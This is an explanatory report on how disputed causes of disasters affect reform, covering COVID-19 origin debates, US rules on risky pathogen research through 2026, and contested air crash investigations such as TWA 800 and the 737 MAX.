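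The American experiment randomly assigned articles but not beliefs, so distrust of China might have led people both to believe in a leak and to want penalties. Distrust of scientists could have a similar effect. In *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey in seven European countries, people who believed that someone had deliberately released the virus from a laboratory had less than half the odds of trusting scientists. The American experiment also mixed an accidental leak with the more extreme theory that the virus was a weapon. Its laboratory article mentioned research on biological weapons, and one of its four questions was whether the Chinese government had created the virus as a weapon.

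In June 2020, Shreedhar and Mourato tested how rival accounts of the pandemic affected support for wildlife rules (*Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation Policies*, 2020). They showed each of 1,081 people in the UK one of four articles laid out like BBC news stories, then asked about several policies, including a ban on most commercial trade in wild animals. The last column of the table compares each group's odds of giving the ban a higher rating with the odds for people who read about an unrelated subject.

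| Article | Average support for the ban (1 to 5) | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| A Scottish monument | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| The virus came from animals | 4.10 | 1.28 |
| It came from animals, and human destruction of nature may be responsible | 4.24 | 1.68 |
| The same, plus a claim that it came from a laboratory | 4.14 | 1.37 |

The article that blamed human destruction of nature had the largest effect. Support for the ban averaged 4.24 among people who read it and 4.14 when the laboratory claim was added. Shreedhar and Mourato write that the added claim weakened the effect, but their direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference, so the fall could easily be chance. People who read the version with the laboratory claim still supported the ban significantly more than people who had read about the monument, so if doubt reduced support, the reduction was small.

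The article also attributed the laboratory claim to President Trump, so readers may have been reacting to him as much as to the possibility of a leak. The survey asked only about wildlife and meat, so it would have missed any increase in support for stricter laboratory safety among readers who became less supportive of a wildlife ban.

It is hard to find a survey from 2026 or earlier that measures whether belief in a laboratory leak increases support for laboratory rules. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* cites a YouGov poll in which 66% of Americans thought the virus definitely or probably began in a laboratory. The group says this belief makes people more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. That is a reasonable guess, but a poll about the virus's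 origin can't confirm it.

### Emotion after a real disaster

A short article in a survey can't reproduce the experience of a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Politics*, Atkeson and Maestas argue that catastrophes change opinion because they combine strong emotions with intense news coverage. Even people who normally avoid the news start to follow it, and journalists have more influence than usual over how the public understands events. Emotion motivates political action especially strongly when people also blame the government. They tested their theory on Hurricane Katrina, which led NBC's evening news on each of the first 14 days.

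If they are right, a dispute over the cause could weaken demand for reform by leaving people angry at nobody in particular. Bolsen and Palm cite supporting research by the political scientist Debra Javeline, who found that people are more likely to protest when they blame a specific target, even if many parties share the blame. After the coach crash, passengers' families might march against the manufacturer if they blamed it alone, but stay at home if they blamed the driver, the depot and the brakes equally.

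Real disasters can also change the views of people who resist arguments in a survey. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, studied several mass shootings that took place while a long-running national survey was collecting answers, between 1987 and 2018. Mass shootings generally increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but school shootings increased support for gun legislation in both parties. The study doesn't separate grief from beliefs about the cause, so it can't show which of them changed people's minds.

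### Public opinion and what legislatures do

Survey experiments are a poor guide to whether a dispute will stop a law. They usually measure opinion within minutes of a single message, while real campaigns repeat their messages for months and opponents answer them. Participants may also be unrepresentative of the public. In Shreedhar and Mourato's sample, for example, 69% were women and only 9% were over 55.

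Supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort, and people who do so won't necessarily vote or campaign for it. Ding and colleagues noted that most Americans thought the president and Congress should address global warming, but only a minority considered it a high priority. Legislators can safely ignore a policy that few voters care much about, even if most support it.

Legislators may also care more about some voters than others. The political scientist Brian Schaffner argues in Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) that most members of Congress represent uncompetitive districts, so they often worry more about their party's primary voters than about the wider public. In interviews described by ProMarket, an economics publication, California legislators whose districts had experienced mass shootings reported intense pressure not to break with their party.

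A majority of Republicans supported every gun policy in Menon's survey except the ban on bump stocks, which fell slightly short of a majority. He and his colleagues think federal legislation stalls because politicians put party loyalty ahead of their voters' views on particular policies. If so, persuading more of the public that guns cause mass shootings would do little to change the law.

An experiment can also make a dispute look less important than it is. In the earlier example of a split legislature, an opponent could defeat the braking standard by keeping a few undecided members unconvinced, even if public support never fell.

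## What happened to reform while the origin of COVID-19 stayed in dispute?

Governments made reforms that addressed both main accounts of COVID-19's origin without waiting to learn which was right. China restricted the trade in wild animals within two months of the first reports of the outbreak. The United States took more than four years to tighten its rules on risky pathogen research and withdrew the new rules a day before they were due to take effect. In July 2026 it replaced them with a ban on federal funding for the experiments it considers most dangerous. The dispute probably slowed the American reforms somewhat, but it had more effect on their content.

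One account is spillover, in which the virus passed from an animal to a person without any scientist's involvement. The other is a research-related accident, in which someone caught the virus while collecting or studying it, or it escaped from a laboratory. Such an accident could have happened even if nobody had engineered the virus.

### The evidence for each account

The strongest evidence for spillover is where the first known patients lived. In 2022 the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey and his colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. The homes clustered around the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals, and even patients with no known link to the market tended to live near it. Some swabs taken at the market after it closed on 1 January 2020 contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus and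 pass it on. Spillover also has a precedent in the SARS virus of 2002, which reached people through the wildlife trade.

Sceptics reply that an infected shopper or trader could have brought the virus to the market, where it then spread. Doctors also looked for early cases partly by asking about the market, so they may have missed patients elsewhere. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or the farms that supplied it, and the live mammals were gone before swabbing began.

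The case for a laboratory accident starts with the outbreak's location. Many Chinese cities sold live wildlife, but the outbreak began in the one with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, whose staff had collected samples from caves more than 1,000 kilometres away. In 2018 American and Wuhan researchers asked a US defence research agency to fund a project that included adding a feature called a furin cleavage site to bat coronaviruses, but the agency refused. The virus that causes COVID-19 has such a site, which helps it infect human cells, and its closest known relatives do not. The institute had also done some coronavirus work under modest containment. SARS had escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004.

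But no public evidence shows that, before the outbreak, the institute held the pandemic virus or one close enough to have become it. Furin cleavage sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses. The Wuhan experiments that the United States is known to have funded used bat viruses only distantly related to the pandemic virus, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reprints an article from *Science*.

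### Missing records and divided agencies

China holds much of the evidence that could settle the dispute. The World Health Organization's (WHO) advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident. It had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but China had not supplied them. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked the group to remove their names from the report.

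The missing sales records could lead investigators to an infected farm, and the missing laboratory notebooks could show that the institute never had the virus. Without these records, supporters of either account can blame China's secrecy for the lack of decisive proof.

US intelligence agencies have been divided since their first joint assessment in August 2021. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such assessments, favoured natural exposure with low confidence, meaning that the information was thin or hard to corroborate. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy moved to the laboratory account in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. The CIA cited no new intelligence when it announced its change. Over the same years, the WHO's advisers continued to lean toward a natural origin.

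In July 2026, the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument over the origin of COVID-19, Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* for the radio network NPR. Fauci led the US infectious disease institute during the pandemic. His diaries may reveal what he believed or feared in 2020, but they can't replace the records from Wuhan.

### Which reforms does each account support?

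| Reform | If the virus came through the wildlife trade | If it came from research |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling live wild animals | Strong support | Little support |
| Testing and hygiene on wildlife and fur farms | Strong support | Little support |
| Limits on gain-of-function research | Little support | Strong support if researchers had enhanced the virus |
| Better laboratory containment and accident reporting | Little support | Strong support |
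| Surveillance of human disease | Support | Support |
| Fast sharing of samples and genetic sequences | Support | Support |

The entries show only what this pandemic adds to the case for each reform. Someone certain that the virus came from a raccoon dog can still want stricter laboratory safety because of the Beijing escape. The entries also don't settle how much a single disputed event should count.

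The research account also covers several possible accidents, which call for different rules. If scientists had enhanced the virus, a ban on gain-of-function research might have prevented the pandemic. If a natural virus infected a technician who was thawing a sample, the ban would have done nothing, but better containment might have helped. If a fieldworker caught it in a bat cave, neither measure would have made much difference, and the remedy would be protective equipment or fewer expeditions. Campaigners who agree that "it came from the lab" may therefore disagree about which precautions are needed.

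Surveillance is harder to classify than the table suggests. Supporters of the animal account usually want scientists to sample wild animals for new viruses to spot dangerous ones early, but some supporters of the research account regard that sampling as a possible cause of the pandemic. In October 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Monitoring hospital patients or sewage avoids the concern about wildlife sampling, because neither brings unknown animal viruses into a laboratory.

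### China acted on wildlife first

On 24 February 2020 the standing committee of China's legislature banned eating almost all wild land animals, including those bred on farms, and trading them for food. The committee acted without a report on the virus's origin. But the head of China's disease control agency had said in January that the virus came from wild animals sold at the Wuhan market, and no powerful group was publicly arguing otherwise.

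The ban had large exceptions, allowing trade in wild animals for fur, medicine and research. In May 2020 officials classified raccoon dogs, mink and foxes as livestock, which kept it legal to farm them for fur. Many scientists now suspect that raccoon dogs carried the virus to the market.

By then Chinese officials were already moving away from the account that had justified the ban. In May 2020 the head of the disease control agency said that the market looked more like a victim of the virus than its source. China still kept the ban on eating wild land animals when it revised its wildlife law in 2022, although it had relaxed a similar ban within months after SARS. A government white paper in 2025 suggested that the virus might have emerged in the United States.

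China also passed a biosecurity law in October 2020 that covers laboratory safety, while still denying that a laboratory was responsible. A government can evidently address a suspected cause without admitting to it. That may be easier in a country where few people can demand an explanation in public, so China's speed is weak evidence of what a democracy could have done.

### The United States changed its laboratory rules twice

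Americans were arguing about gain-of-function research long before COVID-19, particularly after two teams reported in 2011 that they had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration let funding resume under a 2017 framework, provided that a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. Critics have long argued that these policies failed to stop the most dangerous experiments.

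A federal advisory board began discussing further changes in January 2020 but put them on hold so that its members could concentrate on pandemic research, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times*. Serebrov (2022) attributed the review's delay to the pandemic in *US senators call for halt on gain-of-function research until oversight improves*. By then, several senators had lost patience and wanted the White House to halt gain-of-function research until the review was finished.

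The Biden administration's new policy, published in May 2024, required special review for more kinds of study than before, but it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the pandemic and concern about the American-funded experiments in Wuhan prompted the change. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of lax rules, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the experiments under review.

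The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set 6 May 2025 as the date the Biden administration's policy would take effect, which gave laboratories a year to prepare. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and dropped its plans to carry out the Biden policy, according to its *Implementation Update*.

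Universities had already written procedures for the policy that the order cancelled. By 9 May no agency except NIH had told them what to do instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In June NIH set out its terms, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or in places with inadequate oversight. It would suspend the rest at least until the replacement policy was in operation.

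The order's 120 days ran out at the start of September 2025. The White House finished the replacement more than ten months later.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, sorts the research it restricts into four groups.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
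| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent board finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by a listed institution or person | Banned |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution |

An experiment has to meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. First, it must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

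- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

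Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm product.

The second condition is important because ordinary research often meets the first. Suppose a laboratory exposes tuberculosis bacteria to a new antibiotic to find out how resistance develops. If the experiment succeeds, it will produce a resistant strain, one of the seven outcomes. Officials must refuse to fund the work if they think the strain could escape and cause serious harm on a large scale. Otherwise, the restrictions don't apply. Reasonable officials could disagree about the risk, and the policy has no numerical threshold or list of pathogens to settle the matter. It deliberately replaces the lists in earlier rules with a judgement about risk.

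The boundary between banned research and research that a board may approve is also unclear. An experiment "has the potential" for one of the outcomes if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy never defines the "substantial risk" that makes an experiment dangerous rather than potentially dangerous. A potentially dangerous project must also submit a safety plan, which the policy describes as "not a plan on how to allow" such research, although the review is meant to decide whether the project can go ahead.

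The new review board replaces a system in which agencies judged the projects they wanted to fund. Its members must include specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The board should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, but the funding agency still makes the final decision. The board must also report publicly on its recommendations each year. These disclosures provide some of the openness that Lipsitch found lacking in the 2024 policy.

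Researchers must state in writing whether their proposed work falls into either gain-of-function category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a funded project unexpectedly starts to look dangerous, the lead scientist must stop work and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognise or report such work can lose its current funding and its eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is the test under the federal law on false claims, so a university that certifies its work untruthfully risks a fraud case as well as losing a grant.

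The ban applies only to federal money. Universities that receive federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year, but the policy doesn't forbid that research. The policy only encourages companies with no federal grants to adopt similar checks, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. Other laws, such as those on listed dangerous pathogens, still apply to these companies. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would need further legislation, and assigns a working group to explore the options. Purely computational work, such as designing a virus on a computer without making it, also remains eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

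If the pandemic did begin with an accident at the Wuhan institute, the policy would have kept American money out of the institute but would not have stopped experiments that China paid for. It directly affects American laboratories, and no major account places the accident in one.

### Is the government carrying it out?

The policy took effect in stages. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. These dates are slightly uncertain. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article, gives 26 October as the deadline for the board, which fits a count from the policy's publication on 28 July. One passage of the policy also gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for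 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.

NIH had apparently not issued the guidance by 16 November, the day before it was due. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, has entries up to that date. It still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. Three days earlier, NIH had published guidance on a different biosecurity policy, telling the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers.

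The delay is holding up research that NIH suspended in 2025. NIH will lift the suspension only when the agencies have issued their guidance and the board exists. Forty projects were waiting when the policy came out, and about half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Once the suspension is lifted, each project must go through the new review.

NIH is also rewriting its nearly 50-year-old general laboratory safety rules. In August, it proposed extending them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while cutting requirements for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). This is the rule that would matter if a natural virus had infected a technician in Wuhan. It has attracted much less attention than the ban and was still a draft in mid-November.

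### Objections and replies

Microbiologists mainly object that the definitions cover too much. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down research in several of the policy's broad categories would hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

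The U.S. government answers that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against bioterrorism. Under its footnotes, reviewers must also weigh a project's contribution to such products against the harm it might do. This answers only part of the objection. The policy poses little risk to a drug company with a nearly finished vaccine, but a scientist doing basic research may not know whether the work will lead to a product. Huxiu reports that the projects NIH stopped in 2025 included studies of the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, even though these studies did not involve direct work with pathogens.

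Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers can't always predict whether an experiment will make a virus more dangerous. The policy partly allows for this by excluding outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. But with five years of funding at stake, a cautious university might stop borderline work without asking the board. Gronvall told *Science* that the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research.

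Lipsitch has campaigned for stricter controls, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as a defence of his own field. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he says that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He had given the 2025 executive order a similarly cautious welcome, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called its wording vague and too broad. The White House kept much of that wording in the policy, although it had more than a year after the order to fix it.

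Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defends the policy mainly as a way to make oversight independent, arguing in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer judge their own work. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) adds that work with biological agents carries some risk even with strong safeguards, and that scientists share a duty to prevent the most dangerous research. That is a good argument for an outside board, and Segal's call for safer facilities doesn't answer it, because making a building safe doesn't settle whether an experiment is worth doing. But the government could have added such a board to the 2024 policy, so the argument is a weaker justification for an outright ban with such broad categories.

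### The treaty and the bill

The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows how little a reform can gain from being compatible with both accounts of COVID-19's origin. The World Health Assembly adopted it by consensus in May 2025, a day after one of its committees had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It commits countries to better surveillance, to preventing infections from passing from animals to people, and to managing laboratory risks, so a government can support it whether it believes the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

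Negotiators still took more than three years over the treaty, and they postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they would receive in return, such as vaccines. The assembly asked for a finished annex by May 2026 and decided that countries could not sign the treaty until they had adopted the annex. Sixty countries would then have to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Even if countries had met that deadline, the treaty could not have bound any of them within six years of the outbreak.

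The main quarrel in the negotiations was between poorer countries, which wanted guaranteed access to vaccines, and richer ones with large drug industries. They would have had the same quarrel if everyone had agreed that the virus came from an animal. But the origins dispute contributed to mistrust of the WHO in the United States, which left the negotiations in January 2025 and the organisation a year later.

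The main proposal on research in Congress is the Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create an independent board by statute to review risky projects proposed for federal funding. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber in September 2025, where it joined the list of bills awaiting debate. The White House set up its own board by executive policy the following summer. That may have weakened the case for the bill, since its supporters could already claim much of what they wanted.

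### How much of the delay came from the dispute?

The American rules fit the pattern of a reform delayed by a dispute, but most of the delay has other good explanations. The advisory board stopped work in 2020 because its members were busy with the pandemic, and the Biden policy then gave laboratories a year to prepare. The second Trump administration missed its own deadline by more than ten months, although its leading officials strongly favoured the laboratory account and had no need to wait for more evidence.

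The 2017 framework came about six years after the ferret experiments of 2011, and no dispute over a pandemic's origin complicated that debate. The 2024 policy appeared a little over four years after the board first met to discuss it. This rough comparison suggests that rules on pathogen research are slow to write even without such a dispute. One comparison can't prove much, though, especially as the later reformers had an existing framework to build on.

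The dispute probably slowed reform somewhat. *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research*, SEJ's reproduction of a *New York Times* report, describes the 2024 policy as following years of expert deliberation and "a charged public debate" over the origin. During that debate, scientists who supported tighter rules could seem to be accusing colleagues in Wuhan of causing the pandemic, while scientists who opposed them could seem to be covering up for those colleagues. This plausibly made compromise harder, though nobody has measured the effect.

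The dispute most clearly affected how long the rules lasted. Some of the strongest critics of risky research supported the 2024 policy, and laboratories were ready to apply it, but a new administration cancelled it a day before it was due to start. For more than a year afterward, some projects were suspended, but the United States had no working replacement for the reviews the policy would have required. Someone who wanted stricter oversight of all risky research could reasonably count this as a loss, even though the government was promising something tougher.

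### Agreement or a change of government?

The 2026 policy followed a change of government rather than agreement about where the virus came from. The public evidence changed little between May 2024 and July 2026, and the WHO's advisers leaned toward spillover midway through that period. In April 2025 the White House replaced its public information site on COVID-19 with a page arguing for a laboratory leak, and the executive order followed less than three weeks later. Surveys showed the public split by party over the virus's origin, so a president from the other party would have had less reason to prioritize the ban.

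People agreed more about the need for stricter laboratory oversight than about where the virus came from. Two administrations that disagreed about almost everything else in the pandemic both decided that the 2017 framework was too weak. Scientists such as Lipsitch had reached the same view years before COVID-19. The twelve-page policy doesn't mention the pandemic and justifies the ban by the danger of the experiments. Its stated reasoning would therefore still hold if the virus were proven to have come from the market.

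Either party would probably have tightened the rules somewhat, so the dispute mattered mainly for the form the rules took and how easily they can be reversed. The funding ban, with its broad definitions and its bar on work in countries of concern, reflects the views of the people who won the 2024 election. They imposed it by executive action, without needing to persuade Congress or their opponents. A future president who doubts the laboratory account could withdraw it in the same way, whereas repealing a law such as the Risky Research Review Act would take a vote in both chambers.

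## What happens to air safety rules when the cause of a crash is contested?

A dispute over the cause of an air crash usually delays a safety fix but does not prevent it. Aviation regulators can order changes to an aircraft without a vote in the legislature, so opponents can't defeat a fix by splitting that vote. The delay can still be deadly. In two of the five cases below, a second aircraft of the same type crashed before the regulator had dealt with the fault that caused the first crash.

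A regulator's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change a type of aircraft that the regulator considers unsafe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues directives for Boeing's aircraft, and regulators elsewhere usually adopt them. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, can only recommend changes.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled over while approaching Colorado Springs and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The NTSB investigated for 21 months without finding the cause. It considered the most likely explanations to be a fault in the aircraft's controls or an unusually violent wind coming off the mountains. Investigators couldn't use the flight data recorder to decide between them, because it stored only five kinds of measurement, and rudder position wasn't one of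 them.

On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, rolled over and dived near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. It had just hit turbulence from an airliner ahead. Investigators worked out from its path that the rudder had then swung fully to the left, but the parties disagreed about why. Boeing argued that there was no proof of a fault and that a startled pilot could have pressed and held the left pedal. USAir and the pilots' union blamed the hydraulic unit that moves the rudder.

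Inside that unit, a valve with two slides, one inside the other, directs fluid to push the rudder left or right. In 1996 investigators chilled a unit and pumped hot fluid into it, and the outer slide jammed. Boeing's engineers then found in the test data that when the outer slide was stuck, a hard push on the pedal could move the inner slide too far and send the rudder the wrong way. A pilot would naturally press harder, which would keep the rudder turned the wrong way. Such a jam might leave no marks on the metal, so the undamaged valve in the wreckage didn't rule out a design fault.

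In March 1999, four and a half years after the USAir crash, the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely reversed the rudder. Two years later it changed its finding on the United crash to match.

The FAA acted before either finding. In early 1994, before the USAir crash, it ordered airlines to fit a modified valve within five years, because tests after an incident on the ground had shown that the valve could reverse. That modification addressed a different failure from the one the NTSB later blamed, so it might not have saved flight 427. In 1997 the FAA ordered a redesigned valve, and in 2002 it ordered a new rudder control system, which airlines had until 2008 to install. Boeing accepted the 1997 redesign but still maintained that nobody had proved the valve caused a crash.

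Some measures would have helped whether a pilot or a valve moved the rudder. Below a certain speed, the panels on a 737's wings that control its roll cannot counteract a fully deflected rudder. Flight 427 was flying close to that speed. Flying the approach somewhat faster therefore gives a crew a chance to recover. The NTSB also asked in February 1995 for better recorders on all 737s by the end of that year. The FAA considered the deadline impractical and issued a rule in 1997 that gave airlines until 2001 to upgrade older aircraft.

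### TWA 800 and the fuel-tank rule

TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. It was reasonable at first to suspect a bomb or a missile, because more than 250 witnesses reported a streak of light and laboratory tests found traces of explosive on the wreckage. The FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the National Transportation Safety Board's.

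Divers and trawlers recovered more than 95% of the aircraft, and investigators reassembled much of it in a hangar. The damage pointed to an explosion inside the centre fuel tank, and the metal had none of the pitting that a bomb or warhead leaves at close range. The explosive traces could have come from troops the aircraft had carried during the Gulf War, or from a police dog training exercise. The FBI suspended its investigation in November 1997 after finding no evidence of a crime.

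In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the nearly empty tank had exploded. It could not say for certain what had ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit outside the tank had most likely sent too much voltage through the fuel gauge's wiring.

Until then, aircraft designers had assumed that fuel vapour would sometimes be flammable, and had tried to keep every spark away from it. A regulator could tighten that approach by requiring better wiring, but the approach works only if engineers identify every possible source of a spark. The alternative is "inerting", or pumping nitrogen into the tank so that the vapour can't burn. Inerting works whatever causes the spark, though it would do little against a missile. The NTSB recommended work on inerting in December 1996, while the FBI was still investigating whether the crash was a crime.

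The FAA tightened its rules on sparks in 2001 but did not require measures against flammable vapour until July 2008, and it gave airlines about nine years to refit their older aircraft. The missile theory is unlikely to explain this delay, since investigators had ruled out a missile years earlier. The main obstacle was money, as advisory groups with many industry members twice concluded that inerting the fuel tanks would cost far more than it was worth. FAA engineers then developed a simpler and cheaper system. A Thai Airways 737 had also exploded at a Bangkok airport gate in 2001, which made it harder to dismiss the hazard as a freak event.

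### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing 217 people. The captain had left the cockpit, and a relief first officer was alone at the controls. The voice recorder picked up the relief officer repeating "I rely on God" in Arabic as the dive began. The captain came back and asked what was happening. During the dive, someone moved both engines' fuel levers to cutoff. The left and right halves of the elevator, which controls the aircraft's pitch, moved in opposite directions, as they would if one pilot pushed while the other pulled.

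Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the investigation because the aircraft had crashed in international waters, but the two countries disagreed about the cause. In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief officer's control inputs and said it had not determined his reasons. Egypt's civil aviation authority replied that he had been saying an ordinary prayer. It considered an elevator fault a plausible cause, citing sheared rivets in the wreckage. The NTSB had tested several elevator failures and found none that matched the recorded flight.

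The physical evidence favours the NTSB's account, but both Egypt and the United States had a stake in the finding. The Egyptian state owned the airline, and Boeing was a leading American exporter. No outside body with the authority to settle the dispute ever ruled on it.

Each explanation of the crash required a different fix. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the rivets in Boeing 767 elevators, without accepting that the rivets had caused the crash. If the relief officer had crashed the aircraft on purpose, the obvious measures were better mental health care for pilots and a rule against leaving one pilot alone in a cockpit, but this crash did not lead to such a rule.

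Europe responded much more quickly to a similar crash. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into the French Alps, killing 150 people. Within two days a French prosecutor said the co-pilot had acted deliberately, and few people disagreed. A day later, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that two people always be in the cockpit, advice it relaxed in 2016. The lack of dispute can't fully explain the quick response, because Europe made no such recommendation when Mozambique's investigators announced in December 2013 that a captain had locked out his colleague and deliberately crashed an airliner.

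### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing had equipped the MAX with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On this aircraft, a recently installed sensor was giving a false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

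Early attention fell partly on the crew and the airline's mechanics, and there was evidence against both. The evening before the crash, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that moves the tail. The airline then let the aircraft fly again. Boeing emphasised these facts in a public statement in November 2018. American pilots' unions complained that Boeing had never told pilots that MCAS existed.

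The FAA's first response fit the account that blamed the crew. Nine days after the crash, it ordered airlines to update the flight manual to remind pilots of an existing procedure for when the stabilizer on the tail moves by itself. It did not ground the aircraft. Boeing started to rewrite the software while its public statements focused on the airline. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. Congressional investigators published that estimate a year later.

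Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air flight, killing 157 people. Its crew switched off the tail motor, as the procedure required, but couldn't turn the manual wheel for the tail because the plane was flying too fast, so they switched the motor back on. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, later than most other regulators. It allowed flights to resume in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once.

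Indonesia's final report on Lion Air, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including the MAX's design, a faulty sensor, the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions. Like the three explanations of the coach crash, these were all true. They competed as explanations only because Boeing and the FAA had to decide, before the report was published, whether the MAX could keep flying.

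Investigators still disagreed about the second crash after the revised software had been in service for two years. In December 2022, Ethiopian investigators attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical problem dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor and complained that the Ethiopian report had said too little about the crew. The revised software protects against a false reading from one sensor, whatever the cause, so investigators did not have to agree on the cause before it was introduced.

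### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, lost the fuel supply to its engines and crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground.

The 787 has two fuel control switches just below the thrust levers, one for each engine, with positions marked RUN and CUTOFF. Pilots normally use them only on the ground, to start and stop the engines. A pilot has to pull a switch up before moving it, and guards on either side also protect it from accidental knocks, according to *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de.

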